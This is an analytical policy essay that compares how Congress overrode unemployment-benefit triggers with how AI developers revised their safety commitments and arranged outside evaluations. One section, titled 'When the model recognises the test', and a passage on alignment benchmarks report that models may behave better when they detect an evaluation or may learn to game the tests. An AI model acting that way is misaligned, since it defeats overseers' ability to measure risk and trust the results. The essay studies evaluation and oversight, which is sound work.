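For example, suppose two states are in the same long slump. Each week, 0.3% of insured workers lose their jobs and claim benefits, and 3% of those out of work find jobs. In the first state, regular benefits last 26 weeks and the IUR settles at about 5.5%, above the 5% threshold. In the second, they last 16 weeks and it settles at about 3.9%, so the mandatory trigger can fire only in the first state. Workers in the second state run out of benefits ten weeks sooner and get no extension. Even if EB turned on there, they would normally get only eight more weeks.

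A legislature that shortens benefits to keep payroll taxes down is making an ordinary policy choice, possibly without considering EB, and the IUR the state reports afterwards is accurate. The fault lies in a national rule that relies on a number each state can lower in this way.

The TUR largely avoids that problem, but an independent measurement is useful only if the rule has to use it. By September 2021, New York's law no longer gave the state's rate of 7.7% any effect, so nobody needed to dispute it.

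### A developer's reason not to declare a crossing

AI developers have a similar incentive. A developer usually tests its own model, decides whether the results cross a threshold it set itself, and bears the cost of any safeguards or delay that follow. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund's commentary on the blog of the research organisation GovAI, reports that Anthropic gave this incentive as one reason for rewriting its policy in February 2026. Under the old policy, crossing a higher threshold would have required very costly safeguards or even a pause, so the company had an incentive not to declare that it had crossed one. This could have misled the public about the risk.

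Williams and Freund add that the old escape clause could have created another bad incentive. A company that wanted to use it to keep releasing models would have had reason to argue that its model added little danger, even if that was untrue.

Developers do not always act on their incentive to influence the result. Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 when it could have argued harder that Claude Opus 4 fell short of the threshold, though the upgrade caused no delay.

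A developer can also get a favourable result without reporting anything false. It might test a model half-heartedly, or train it on problems that resemble the tests of good behaviour. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that companies publish results on alignment benchmarks (tests of whether a model behaves as its developer intends), but that it is hard to tell whether training just taught the models to game them. The developer may not know either, since ordinary training can have this effect unintentionally.

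One remedy is to reduce the burden that crossing a threshold places on a developer. Anthropic's new policy did this, and in November the company declared that it had met its threshold for automated research, which mostly required it to do more logging, research and reporting. This is consistent with the idea that companies are more candid when candor brings a lighter burden, though one case can't establish it. The disadvantage is that Anthropic reduced the burden partly by promising less. When the federal government took over the full cost of EB, by contrast, claimants still got the same benefits. A government could similarly pay part of the cost of protecting model weights from foreign spies, but it would be much harder to compensate a developer for months lost to its competitors.

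### What outside evaluators may see and publish

The other remedy is to have an outside party do the measuring. In early 2026, Anthropic argued that broad outside review was not yet feasible because no well-established organisations existed to do it. Williams and Freund replied that the company could help create such organisations by committing to use them. Until then, they wrote, Anthropic would set its own goals, judge its own progress and decide what to redact.

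By the autumn, both Anthropic and OpenAI had promised outside evaluators much more freedom, but the details were disputed. Stan (2026), in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*, relays a Reuters report based on two people who knew about the negotiations. They said that until at least 5 October, both companies wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish because they feared losing trade secrets. One added that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed by 8 October. OpenAI replied that it did not want to approve whole reports, usually removed only secret details, and let evaluators disclose large cuts.

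Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it had worked with before decided for themselves what to publish, but that it kept the right to review and approve reports by new evaluators. This is hard to reconcile with the terms of a METR review from the following week. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) states that Anthropic had the right to veto publication and to redact any part of the text. Anthropic used neither right, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. They had agreed to those terms before Anthropic announced a new arrangement on 15 October, and they expected later work to have different terms.

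Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes a new arrangement in which a METR team gets "employee-like access" and publishes its own risk assessments, which Anthropic can't veto. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the company gives the six evaluators equipment and workspace, and can still require them to redact certain sensitive findings.

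METR's November study of how fast Anthropic was progressing shows what such access can achieve. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the study for eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) adds that METR controlled its methods and conclusions, but that Anthropic could decline individual requests. The evaluators worked from records and interviews, and neither asked for nor received access to try the unreleased models themselves, so they audited Anthropic's measurements more than they made their own.

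Even so, METR corrected Anthropic's public account of the acceleration, which no outsider could have done from the public version alone. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, but it could not stop an unwelcome conclusion, because METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether the findings depended on the missing material.

Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In comments that Brinsa quotes from the Associated Press, he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. The argument is serious, because publishing the details might speed up the process that worries METR. But it only justifies withholding them from competitors, not from a public body that can keep them secret.

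A committee of the British House of Commons is now testing this distinction. Anthropic refused to give it the unredacted study. The committee's chair replied on 4 December with a letter, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (Byrne, 2026), asking for a confidential copy by 11 December.

OpenAI's arrangements are more limited. In September, Sam Altman, its chief executive, pledged to give outside evaluators "employee level" access. On 16 November, the company announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*). OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask the evaluators to delay publication. NPR says the programme is much more restrictive than Altman promised (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Mowshowitz agrees, although he welcomes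 the programme and the choice of evaluators (*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, 2026).

Staff from Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own alignment tests, under terms published in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. OpenAI must approve the staff and decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce takes no payment and will report which requests OpenAI declined. The table compares these terms with those of METR's two recent reviews at Anthropic.

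| | METR's October review at Anthropic | METR's November study at Anthropic | Transluce's pilot at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Internal risk report only | Internal data and interviews; Anthropic could decline requests | Selected models, tests and records; OpenAI decides on further requests |
| Company's power over publication | Veto and redaction | Redaction of non-public information | Redaction requests; no results on internal-only models |
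| What the evaluator can disclose about limits | Whether there were redactions | Whether there were redactions and whether they mattered | Declined requests and whether restrictions affected the conclusions |

The restriction on internal-only models could matter a great deal, because METR's estimate of the acceleration at Anthropic rose when it included unreleased models, and Transluce could not publish a result of that kind. OpenAI does let Transluce give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and take disputes over access and redactions there. Someone with authority over the company would therefore learn of an alarming result, but the public might not until the model was released.

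Delays can have a similar effect, especially when AI is progressing quickly. A contract should therefore set a maximum delay and let the evaluator publish its main conclusion immediately if it bears on whether a threshold has been crossed.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators inside a company also depend on employees being willing to talk to them. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". The Associated Press reported both sides in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

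The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was part of his job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

The public evidence doesn't show who is right. Both accounts could be partly true, since someone can break a confidentiality rule while doing work the company asked for. Either way, other employees may now be more careful about what they tell an evaluator, which could make the evaluator's findings too favourable even if nobody alters the data.

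Written rules could reduce this problem if they specify which subjects employees may discuss with evaluators and protect employees who keep to those subjects. OpenAI's protocols for its new evaluators cover discussions with employees. The protection would be stronger if an employee accused of breaking such rules could appeal to someone outside management.

### When the model recognises the test

An AI model may behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested, whereas unemployment doesn't fall because the Bureau of Labor Statistics is conducting a survey. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, the capabilities and safety report released with the model in November 2026, described more signs than before that the model recognised when it was being evaluated (quoted in Mowshowitz, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card*, 2026). Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*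 (2026) cites earlier joint work with OpenAI showing that awareness of evaluation and oversight affects how models behave.

The possibility that a model recognises a test weakens reassuring results more than alarming ones. If a model deceives its testers, the developer has learned something important whether or not the model recognised the test, but a model that behaves well may have done so only because it recognised the test. An independent evaluator who runs the same test will get the same misleading result, so independence alone doesn't help.

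Outside evaluators might get more reliable results if they could observe a model's ordinary work inside the company. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the final version of a model is not enough, partly because the model may behave differently when it suspects a test and partly because some dangers arise long before release. Six Apollo staff will spend four months at OpenAI studying how models behave during training, in evaluations and in the company's own use. A model's behaviour across thousands of routine tasks is probably harder to distort than its behaviour in a short test, although the model may suspect that someone is monitoring those tasks too.

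### What statistical agencies have that AI evaluators lack

The Bureau of Labor Statistics doesn't need New York's permission to estimate unemployment there. It has public funding and a legal mandate, and it gets much of its information by surveying households rather than requesting state records. New York can't edit the result or delay its release. METR, by contrast, has access to Anthropic's records only because the company agreed.

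An official agency can still be pressured. In August 2025, President Trump dismissed the commissioner of the Bureau of Labor Statistics after a weak jobs report. But the Bureau still had a permanent staff and established procedures, and a state that dislikes its unemployment rate cannot dismiss the commissioner.

The Bureau also applies the same definition of unemployment in every state and every month. AI evaluators have few equivalent standards. METR came closest early in 2026, when Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the same month-long exercise. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* says each company gave access to its most capable internal models. Most other evaluations cover one company and use methods chosen for that evaluation, so the results are hard to compare.

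Cotra argues that it is too early to talk about "verifying" companies' claims about losing control of AI, because there are no settled methods for measuring that risk and the claims are too vague to confirm or disprove. She wants evaluators to publish as much of their evidence as possible, so that outside scientists can reach their own conclusions and judge whether the evaluators did a good job. Otherwise, companies could hire friendly evaluators and few people would notice. METR's November study fell short of her standard because of its redactions.

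A measurement can be trustworthy even when the data behind it is secret. The Bureau never reveals how individual households answered its survey, but people can rely on the unemployment rate because the Bureau publishes its methods and uses them consistently. AI evaluators often have to keep their data secret and decide how to interpret it, so readers must trust their judgement as well as their honesty. An evaluator could reduce the need for that trust by publishing its method and the result that would count as crossing the threshold before it sees the company's data.

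## Planning for override: what Congress did with unemployment benefits

Congress has rarely left the length of unemployment benefits to EB's triggers alone. Whittaker and Isaacs (2021), in *Current Status of Unemployment Insurance (UI) Benefits*, count nine temporary extensions between 1958 and 2020, seven of which Congress passed after creating EB.

The only recession in that period without a temporary extension began in January 1980. EB's national trigger turned on benefits in every state that July, just as the recession ended. The same trigger had turned on in February 1975, but during that deeper recession Congress also funded up to 26 additional weeks. Congress abolished the national trigger in 1981 and has passed a temporary extension in every recession since.

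### Nine temporary extensions

The weeks in the table are in addition to regular benefits. From 1971 people could usually draw Extended Benefits (EB) as well, but the 1991 extension replaced EB. The 63-week maximum of the 2008 programme applied only in states where EB was not in effect.

| Enacted | Position in the recession | Most extra weeks | Ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1958 | Two months after it ended | 13 | June 1959 |
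| March 1961 | One month after it ended | 13 | June 1962 |
| December 1971 | 13 months after it ended | 13 | March 1973 |
| December 1974 | Three months before it ended | 26 | January 1978 |
| September 1982 | Two months before it ended | 16 | June 1985 |
| November 1991 | Eight months after it ended | 33 | April 1994 |
| March 2002 | Four months after it ended | 26 | March 2004 |
| June 2008 | Six months after it began | 63 | December 2013 |
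| March 2020 | One month after it began | 49 | September 2021 |

Five of the nine came after the recession ended, and two came in its last months. The Congressional Research Service explains that nobody knows at first that a recession has begun. The National Bureau of Economic Research, the private body that dates American recessions, often announces the start at least three months after the fact, and the damage to employment may not be clear for several quarters.

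Politics caused some of the delay in 1991. That August, Congress passed an extension that would take effect only if the President separately declared a budget emergency. President George H. W. Bush signed the bill but made no declaration, so nobody received the extended benefits. He vetoed a second bill in October and signed a third in November.

Still, the end of a recession is a misleading deadline for these laws, because the number of people running out of benefits usually peaks after output stops falling. The 1991 extension came eight months after the recession ended but eight months before unemployment peaked. It was too late for many people who lost their jobs in 1990 but in time for many who lost them in 1991.

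Congress can also extend benefits before the permanent rule is triggered. The 2008 extension began in July, three months before the national unemployment rate reached the 6.5% threshold for Extended Benefits.

### The extension of 2008–2013

The 2008 programme, Emergency Unemployment Compensation, began with 13 extra weeks in every state, and Congress amended it 11 times. In November 2008 it raised the basic extension to 20 weeks and added a second tier of 13 weeks for states with a TUR of at least 6% or an IUR of at least 4%. A year later there were four tiers totalling up to 53 weeks. With 26 weeks of regular benefits and 20 of EB, a worker in a state with very high unemployment could draw benefits for 99 weeks.

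This was also a state-contingent policy. The upper tiers turned on when a state's unemployment reached a set level, and the Department of Labor published the readings every week. But Congress left out the lookback, so a state could keep its tiers while unemployment stayed high without rising. Congress also changed the levels while the program was running. In 2012 it raised the threshold for the third tier from a total unemployment rate of 6% to 7%, and for the fourth from 8.5% to 9%. By that September the maximum was down to 47 weeks of benefits.

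Each law had an expiry date, and Congress sometimes failed to extend the programme in time. The Congressional Research Service's *Emergency Unemployment Compensation (EUC08)* (2014) lists five lapses in the programme's legal authority. Four came in 2010 and lasted 2, 11, 49 and 16 days. The fifth lasted 3 days at the end of 2012.

Other counts differ because they cover different lapses or periods. *Extending Unemployment Insurance Benefits in Recessions* (Congdon and Vroman 2021) reports three breaks in coverage during 2010, probably leaving out the two-day lapse, which states handled administratively. Chodorow-Reich and colleagues count seven lapses in emergency benefits between 2002 and 2012. Their period also includes the extension that began in 2002, which would account for the other two.

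Congress restored benefits retroactively after the longer lapses, but people still went without the money for up to seven weeks. Many had stopped filing claims when the programme ended and had to apply again when it resumed. State agencies learned to tell claimants to keep filing after the benefit ended, in case Congress revived it, though some agencies found this difficult to explain.

The final expiry was much more abrupt than anything in the programme's tiers. According to Chodorow-Reich and colleagues, the maximum number of extra weeks fell from 67 to zero in January 2014. The 67 weeks combined 47 from the temporary programme with 20 from EB. EB had begun turning off in most states in 2012, and where it was already off, the largest possible drop was 47 weeks. The drop happened because the law expired and Congress did not renew it, not because unemployment had reached a particular level.

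The temporary programme paid out $230 billion, compared with $29.5 billion for EB between 2008 and 2013. Even EB's payments depended heavily on new legislation. Congdon and Vroman cite an estimate that more than two-thirds of the people who started on EB between 2008 and 2012 qualified only because their states had adopted the TUR trigger after Congress took over the cost.

### The pandemic extensions

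In March 2020 Congress acted before most of the damage had appeared in the data. It created PEUC, the temporary extension described earlier, a $600 weekly supplement, and Pandemic Unemployment Assistance, a programme for the self-employed and others without regular coverage. EB began turning on in some states less than a month later.

Brookings' *Unemployment Insurance Extended Benefits will lapse too soon without policy changes*, written in the summer of 2020, warned that EB could start to turn off by the following spring even if national unemployment was still above 8.5%. EB did turn off early in many states, though unemployment also fell faster than in that scenario. Congress responded by lengthening PEUC rather than correcting the formula behind the IUR. While PEUC, a temporary programme, was paying people, the faults in the permanent one did less harm, which probably made them easier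 to ignore.

The temporary programmes all had fixed end dates. The $600 supplement stopped in July 2020, and the other programmes were due to end on 26 December. Congress passed an extension on 21 December, but President Trump did not sign it until the 27th, a day after the benefits lapsed.

A one-day gap in the law led to weeks of missed payments. States had already told recipients that their benefits were ending and had begun removing them from state systems. The new law also changed the eligibility rules and added 11 weeks of PEUC. Agencies had to wait for federal guidance and then reprogram their computers, many of them very old. As of 30 January, 13 states had still not confirmed that they were paying PEUC, according to The Century Foundation's *Tardy Stimulus Action Causes Pandemic Unemployment Benefit Delays* (2021). Wisconsin officials expected to start paying the new weeks in March.

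The Century Foundation estimated that unemployed people received $17.6 billion less than they were due in the first four weeks of January, a shortfall of 38%. This estimate may be too high, since it relies on the pandemic claims data that overcounted people on benefits, and about a third of the expected payments were in the programme for the self-employed. But the delay itself is well documented, and states eventually owed people money they had needed in January.

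People on EB were in a better position because their benefits did not depend on the December deadline. States could keep paying them and quickly add the new $300 supplement.

### The states that left early in 2021

Congress next extended the pandemic programmes to early September 2021. The programmes ran through voluntary agreements between the states and the Department of Labor (Congressional Research Service, 2022), so a state could withdraw at any time. Many did, mostly because they thought the benefits were keeping people from taking jobs.

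The number of states that withdrew early depends on the programme. *Did Pandemic Unemployment Benefits Reduce Employment* (Holzer, Hubbard and Strain, 2021) counts 26 that left at least one programme early, and 18 that left both the weekly supplement and Pandemic Unemployment Assistance in June. *Pandemic Unemployment Assistance*, a report by Congress's auditor, the GAO, counts 20 that ended that programme in June and July. *Early Withdrawal of Pandemic Unemployment Insurance* (Coombs, Dube and colleagues, 2021) counts 22 that ended all the supplemental benefits in June. More than two million workers lost their benefits entirely, and over a million others lost $300 a week.

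Economists could compare these states with the ones that kept paying. Coombs and colleagues used bank records for 16,253 people receiving benefits in April 2021. According to the 2022 version of their paper, by early September withdrawal had reduced the share still receiving benefits by 36.3 percentage points and raised the share in work by 6.8 points, or about one more person in work for every five fewer on benefits. The average person had lost $2,529 in benefits by then. Raymond Kluender, one of the economists, told Harvard Magazine (*Why Aid Cuts Didn't End Worker Shortages*) that people earned about one extra dollar for every seven they lost.

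*Did Pandemic Unemployment Benefits Increase Unemployment* (2023), by Holzer and his co-authors, found a stronger effect on job-finding. The flow of prime-age unemployed people into work rose by about two-thirds after states withdrew. An earlier working-paper version estimated that national unemployment would have been about 0.3 percentage points lower in July and August if every state had ended both programmes in June. But withdrawal also cut by 5% the share of households that had no difficulty meeting their expenses, and Holzer and his co-authors call the overall effect on welfare "ambiguous".

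These findings conflict less than they seem to, because one study measures how many people on benefits in April had jobs by September, while the other measures how quickly unemployed people found work. Both support the governors' claim that some people would go back to work sooner, but neither suggests that most people who lost benefits soon had wages to replace them.

### Would automatic triggers have done better?

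A simulation by Chodorow-Reich and colleagues makes the case for automatic extensions harder than it seems from Congress's record of late starts and missed deadlines. They simulated a large set of workers in each state, whose weekly movements into and out of work matched official statistics, and applied different benefit rules to them over 2001–2015.

The 18 designs differed in how many weeks of benefits the national Sahm rule added and in whether benefits had a hard or a soft landing. A state's unemployment rate could add further weeks, in a single tier of 26 weeks in some designs and in three or four tiers in others.

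Chodorow-Reich and colleagues judged each design on coverage and targeting. Coverage is the share of long-term unemployment for which people would have had benefits, and it largely determines the cost. Targeting is how weak the labour market was when people received those benefits, which they measured by the unemployment rate and the number of vacancies per unemployed person.

Congress's actual extensions covered about as much as the four-tier design without the Sahm rule, or the three-tier design with 26 weeks of the Sahm rule. Replacing these improvised extensions with either design would have cost almost nothing extra, but Chodorow-Reich and colleagues found that Congress targeted benefits better, concentrating them in weaker labour markets than automatic designs of similar cost would have.

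In 1994 the federal Advisory Council took a sharply different view, calling temporary extensions "extremely inefficient" and neither well timed nor well targeted. But the council was judging earlier programmes, and the 2008 extension began sooner. Most of its weeks of benefits also eventually depended on each state's unemployment rate. Congress could set the unemployment thresholds after seeing how bad the slump was, whereas the simulated rules used the same thresholds in 2001 and 2008. The simulation therefore compares fixed triggers with triggers that Congress kept adjusting, and the adjusted triggers were better targeted.

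Chodorow-Reich and colleagues give several reasons not to conclude that Congress should carry on as it has. Benefits lapsed repeatedly, and the cut in January 2014 was extreme. Workers who know how long their benefits will last can plan their spending and job search. People with jobs may also save less in a downturn if they can count on longer benefits, which would support demand. And Congress may not act in the next recession as it did in the last two.

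The study does not measure the harm from late payments or from not knowing whether the next one will come. It also compares only two recessions, and Congress passed a large extension in both. A single recession in which Congress failed to agree on one would change the result considerably.

### The case for each side

The argument for a rule rests mainly on what happens when Congress does nothing. With an expiry date, benefits end unless supporters can get a bill through both chambers and signed by the President. If benefits instead continued until unemployment fell to a certain level, opponents would have to pass a bill to end them sooner. The Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *How to replace COVID relief deadlines with automatic ‘triggers’* recommends this kind of "off-trigger" and notes that Congress could still pass a law to pay more or less than the rule required.

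Congress has used an off-trigger before. A March 1993 law cut the extra weeks for new claimants once national unemployment had been below 7% for two months in a row. That happened in late summer, and from 12 September the maximum fell from 26 weeks to 15 in states with high unemployment, and from 20 to 10 elsewhere.

The American Enterprise Institute's *Automatic Stimulus* (2022) argues for leaving the decision to the lawmakers in office at the time. It applies a proposal by Senators Ron Wyden and Michael Bennet to the two most recent downturns. Under the proposal, extra federal benefits after the 2007–2009 recession would have lasted nearly two years longer in every state, including those with low unemployment. In a few states they would still have been available just before the pandemic, when national unemployment was at its lowest since the 1960s. Under one provision, 1.2 million people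 would have been receiving expanded benefits in December 2022.

These results are a good argument against those thresholds but a weaker one against triggers in general, because Chodorow-Reich and colleagues found several designs that would have cost about the same as Congress's extensions. The American Enterprise Institute also assumes that Congress paid what lawmakers thought appropriate. That is reasonable for the laws they passed, but nobody chose seven weeks without benefits in the summer of 2010 as the right policy.

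The pandemic offers a better argument for discretion. EB can only lengthen benefits for people who had regular ones, so changing its thresholds would not have helped a self-employed driver whose customers disappeared in March 2020. Congress could create a new programme within weeks because it was not limited to what earlier lawmakers had imagined.

A rule for ordinary recessions would leave Congress free to do that again. The strongest arrangement is probably a permanent trigger with moderate thresholds, which Congress can add to when a slump is unusually deep or strange. Its main disadvantage is that benefits would sometimes start or continue when not needed, and lawmakers might find it hard to stop them.

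### Why reform stalls

Many economists have recommended automatic extensions for decades, but the way Congress counts costs discourages it from enacting them. The Congressional Budget Office estimates how much a bill would add to spending compared with current law. Current law includes EB but no future emergency extension, however likely one is.

Suppose a new trigger would pay out $100 billion in a severe recession, and the budget office puts the chance of such a recession in the next ten years at 40%. The bill would have an expected cost of $40 billion, and its sponsors might have to find tax increases or spending cuts to match. Without the trigger, Congress would probably pass a $100 billion emergency bill anyway if the recession came. Expected spending is therefore about $40 billion either way, but the budget office counts it in advance only if the trigger is in the law.

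Emergency bills also tend to be exempt from the requirement to match new spending with savings. Congress treated all but three of the laws behind the 2008 programme as emergency spending or made them part of larger appropriations. One of the three exceptions, passed in November 2009, cost $2.42 billion and extended a payroll tax on employers to raise $2.58 billion. Offsets repeatedly caused conflict. In one Senate debate, Jim Bunning said that he supported the programmes in the bill but would vote for it only if Congress paid for them.

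Jonathan Gruber, one of the economists behind the simulation, told MIT News in *Economists weigh a new approach to unemployment insurance* that scoring is in some sense the reason "we never get automatic triggers". If scoring instead compared a reform with what Congress usually does, a bill that only automated the usual response would be scored as costing almost nothing.

The present method has some justification, however, because a future Congress might spend less than its predecessors, and a permanent trigger would make that harder. If the budget office assumed that every past emergency programme would return, lawmakers could make temporary spending permanent without ever showing a cost. As a reasonable compromise, the office could publish both estimates, so that members could see how much of a trigger's cost they would probably incur anyway.

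Automatic triggers face obstacles besides scoring. Some lawmakers think the extensions have been too generous and would oppose an automatic version whatever it cost. Others may prefer a vote in each recession because it lets them attach conditions or take credit for the help. A new trigger would cost least to adopt and be easiest to design calmly when unemployment is low, but that is also when the need for one is least obvious.

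### Telling a correction from an evasion

An override can preserve a rule's purpose or defeat it. In December 2010, Congress let states use the longer, three-year lookback because EB was about to turn off while unemployment was still above 8%. This corrected a trigger that was responding to something other than the scarcity of jobs, which was the reason for having EB. By contrast, when New York's TUR trigger lapsed in September 2021, unemployment there was 7.7% and the trigger was measuring it accurately. The main change was that the state would now have to pay half the cost.

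An observer can therefore judge an override by what changed shortly before it. If new evidence showed that the reading no longer matched conditions, the override may well be a correction. If the reading was still sound but following it had become more expensive, evasion is more likely. New York had written its lapse into law in advance, which made the lapse predictable but did not change the reason for it.

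Who pays is also a rough guide to whether a decision-maker is avoiding a burden. Congress took on billions of dollars in spending each time it extended benefits, which suggests it wasn't avoiding one, although politicians can gain votes by spending public money. A state that ended the federal programmes in June 2021 saved almost nothing, because the federal government paid for the benefits.

The 2021 withdrawals are also hard to classify because the September end date was set in advance and wasn't tied to any measure of the labour market. The governors disputed whether the benefits were still needed, and they could point to employers who were short of workers. Their case would have been easier to judge if they had said beforehand how much they expected employment to rise, and at what unemployment rate they would bring the benefits back.

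States can also evade a rule while following it to the letter. From 2010, a state that cut its weekly benefit amounts risked losing the federal extension. The condition did not cover how long regular benefits lasted, and from 2011 several states reduced the number of weeks instead. For someone on $300 a week, a cut from 26 weeks to 20 lowers the maximum total from $7,800 to $6,000. Cutting the weekly amount to about $231 would have caused the same loss, but the rule would have penalised it. The Congressional Research Service notes that these states may have been short of money, so they were not necessarily trying to get round the rule.

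North Carolina openly broke the condition by reducing weekly benefit amounts from July 2013. The federal government enforced the penalty, and the state's residents lost the federal extension six months before everyone else. But the penalty fell on unemployed people who had not made the decision. It would have been a better deterrent if the legislature had borne more of it.

A single override rarely proves much about motives, but a series can show where a rule is faulty. Congress relaxed EB's lookback seven times between 1972 and 1976, which pointed to a defect, and the last change fixed part of it permanently. But the three-year lookback introduced in 2010 expired at the end of 2013, leaving the original two-year version to cause the same trouble in the next long slump.

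A law can plan for this by setting terms for its own override. It could require whoever sets a trigger aside to publish its reading, name the part of the rule that has failed and give an end date for the override. If Congress overrode the same part twice for the same reason, the law could require the Department of Labor to propose a permanent fix. Congress could ignore such a requirement, because it can repeal any law it has passed, but it would have to do so publicly.

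## Planning for revision: what AI developers did with their commitments

Congress must pass a new law to set aside its unemployment triggers, but an AI developer can rewrite its commitment with its board's approval. Anthropic has revised its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) eight times since publishing it in September 2023. Some revisions clarified confusing terms, and a few made the policy stricter. But in February 2026, the company withdrew its promise to stop if it could not make its models safe.

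### A promise to pause and its exception

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) publicly committed the company "not to train or deploy" models that could cause a catastrophe unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Taken at face value, this required Anthropic to pause training or deployment whenever its safeguards were not ready, whatever competitors were doing.

The policy also had an escape clause in a footnote, and Williams and Freund show how Anthropic widened it. In 2023 the company could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a "clearly bad actor" was developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and AI could help prevent it. From October 2024, it could lower its safeguards if any other developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections, even if that developer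 was not malicious and no catastrophe was near.

The wider clause covered a situation that was likely to arise. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in November 2026 that the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, as Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. When one of them reaches a threshold, another is probably close behind. Anyone who knew only the headline promise would then have expected Anthropic to pause, although the footnote indicated that it might carry on.

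Anthropic also relaxed several smaller terms at about the time they began to constrain it. In October 2024 it disclosed that it had finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline. The new version of its policy allowed six months, because the company had found that the shorter interval led to rushed work. In March 2025 it dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level by the time it had models at the level below. About seven weeks later it activated ASL-3, which would probably have made the tests for ASL-4 due. It also relaxed the rules on insiders eight days before it released Claude Opus 4.

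Each change had a plausible reason. Three days is a trivial delay, and Anthropic had concluded that dangerous capabilities don't arrive in neat levels. The timing is still a weakness, because Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, only requires the company to publish a revision by the day it takes effect, so it can loosen a term and rely on the looser version immediately.

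Other revisions made the policy stricter. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews of risk reports and to approve the reviewers. In July the company promised to disclose every redaction in a public risk report. But the July revision also loosened one requirement. Anthropic must now show the full report to at least 200 employees, rather than to all staff with regular clearance.

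### Five wordings of the AI research threshold

Anthropic's first RSP had no threshold for AI research. The closest equivalent was its threshold for a model's ability to survive and spread on its own. In October 2024, Anthropic changed that threshold from a trigger for stricter safeguards to a "checkpoint" for further tests, and added one for AI research. It has since reworded the research threshold four times.

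| Date | What a model, or AI progress as a whole, has to reach |
|---|---|
| October 2024 | A model can significantly advance AI development |
| March 2025 | Lower level: a model can do all the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic. Higher level: it can dramatically accelerate the growth of effective compute |
| February 2026 | A model could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one |
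| April 2026 | As in February, but the doubling refers to overall AI capabilities, not to researchers' productivity |
| July 2026 | As in April, but a speed-up from AI does not count if it only offsets a slowdown elsewhere |

The April rewording increased how much AI must contribute to reach the threshold. The February wording could mean doubling either researchers' productivity or the pace of progress, and Anthropic chose the pace of progress, which is more demanding. If progress rises with the square root of research effort, making every researcher twice as productive speeds up progress by about 41%, while doubling the pace takes a fourfold gain in productivity. Anthropic had good reason to choose this reading, since the danger comes from faster progress and not from more productive researchers.

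Anthropic's removal of the lower level in February matters more. It came two weeks after the company announced, on 10 February, that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, could not yet replace an entry-level researcher. Anthropic added that ruling this out with confidence was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgement than it would like.

This looks evasive, as it would if a legislature repealed a trigger just as unemployment approached it. But crossing the lower level would not have burdened Anthropic much. It would have had to write an "affirmative case" identifying the main risks from a model pursuing goals of its own and explaining how it had reduced them to an acceptable level. Anthropic had already promised a report on sabotage risks for every model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, and it published one for Opus 4.6 on the day of the announcement.

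The risk reports that Anthropic introduced in February continue much of this work, but they do not have to conclude that the risk is acceptable. A report can conclude that the risk is high and explain why the company is going ahead anyway. Removing the lower level therefore saved Anthropic little effort, but the company no longer has to meet the standard that came with that level.

The later rewordings did not keep the company below the threshold for long. In November it declared that it had met the July version.

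### What version 3.0 removed, kept and added

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) divides the company's old requirements into two lists. The first contains what Anthropic will do regardless of what its competitors do, such as keeping the ASL-3 protections. The second contains measures it thinks every leading developer should take to keep catastrophic risk low. Anthropic will promote these measures but "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

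Anthropic removed the language that implied a pause, along with the higher safety levels. The old policy had called for protection against theft by hostile states once models became capable enough, a standard that the research organisation RAND calls Security Level 4 (SL4). The new policy recommends that protection to the industry instead. Anthropic also dropped radiological and nuclear weapons from its list of risks. Williams and Freund found no explanation for this and suggest that the company may no longer expect those risks to lead to a catastrophe.

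Anthropic did not weaken any safeguard already in place. It added the risk reports, a public roadmap of safety goals and the promises to delay in certain competitive situations. It also promised to make a significant effort to match any competitor's safeguard that is clearly better than its own and costs no more to adopt, but it need not delay a model in the meantime.

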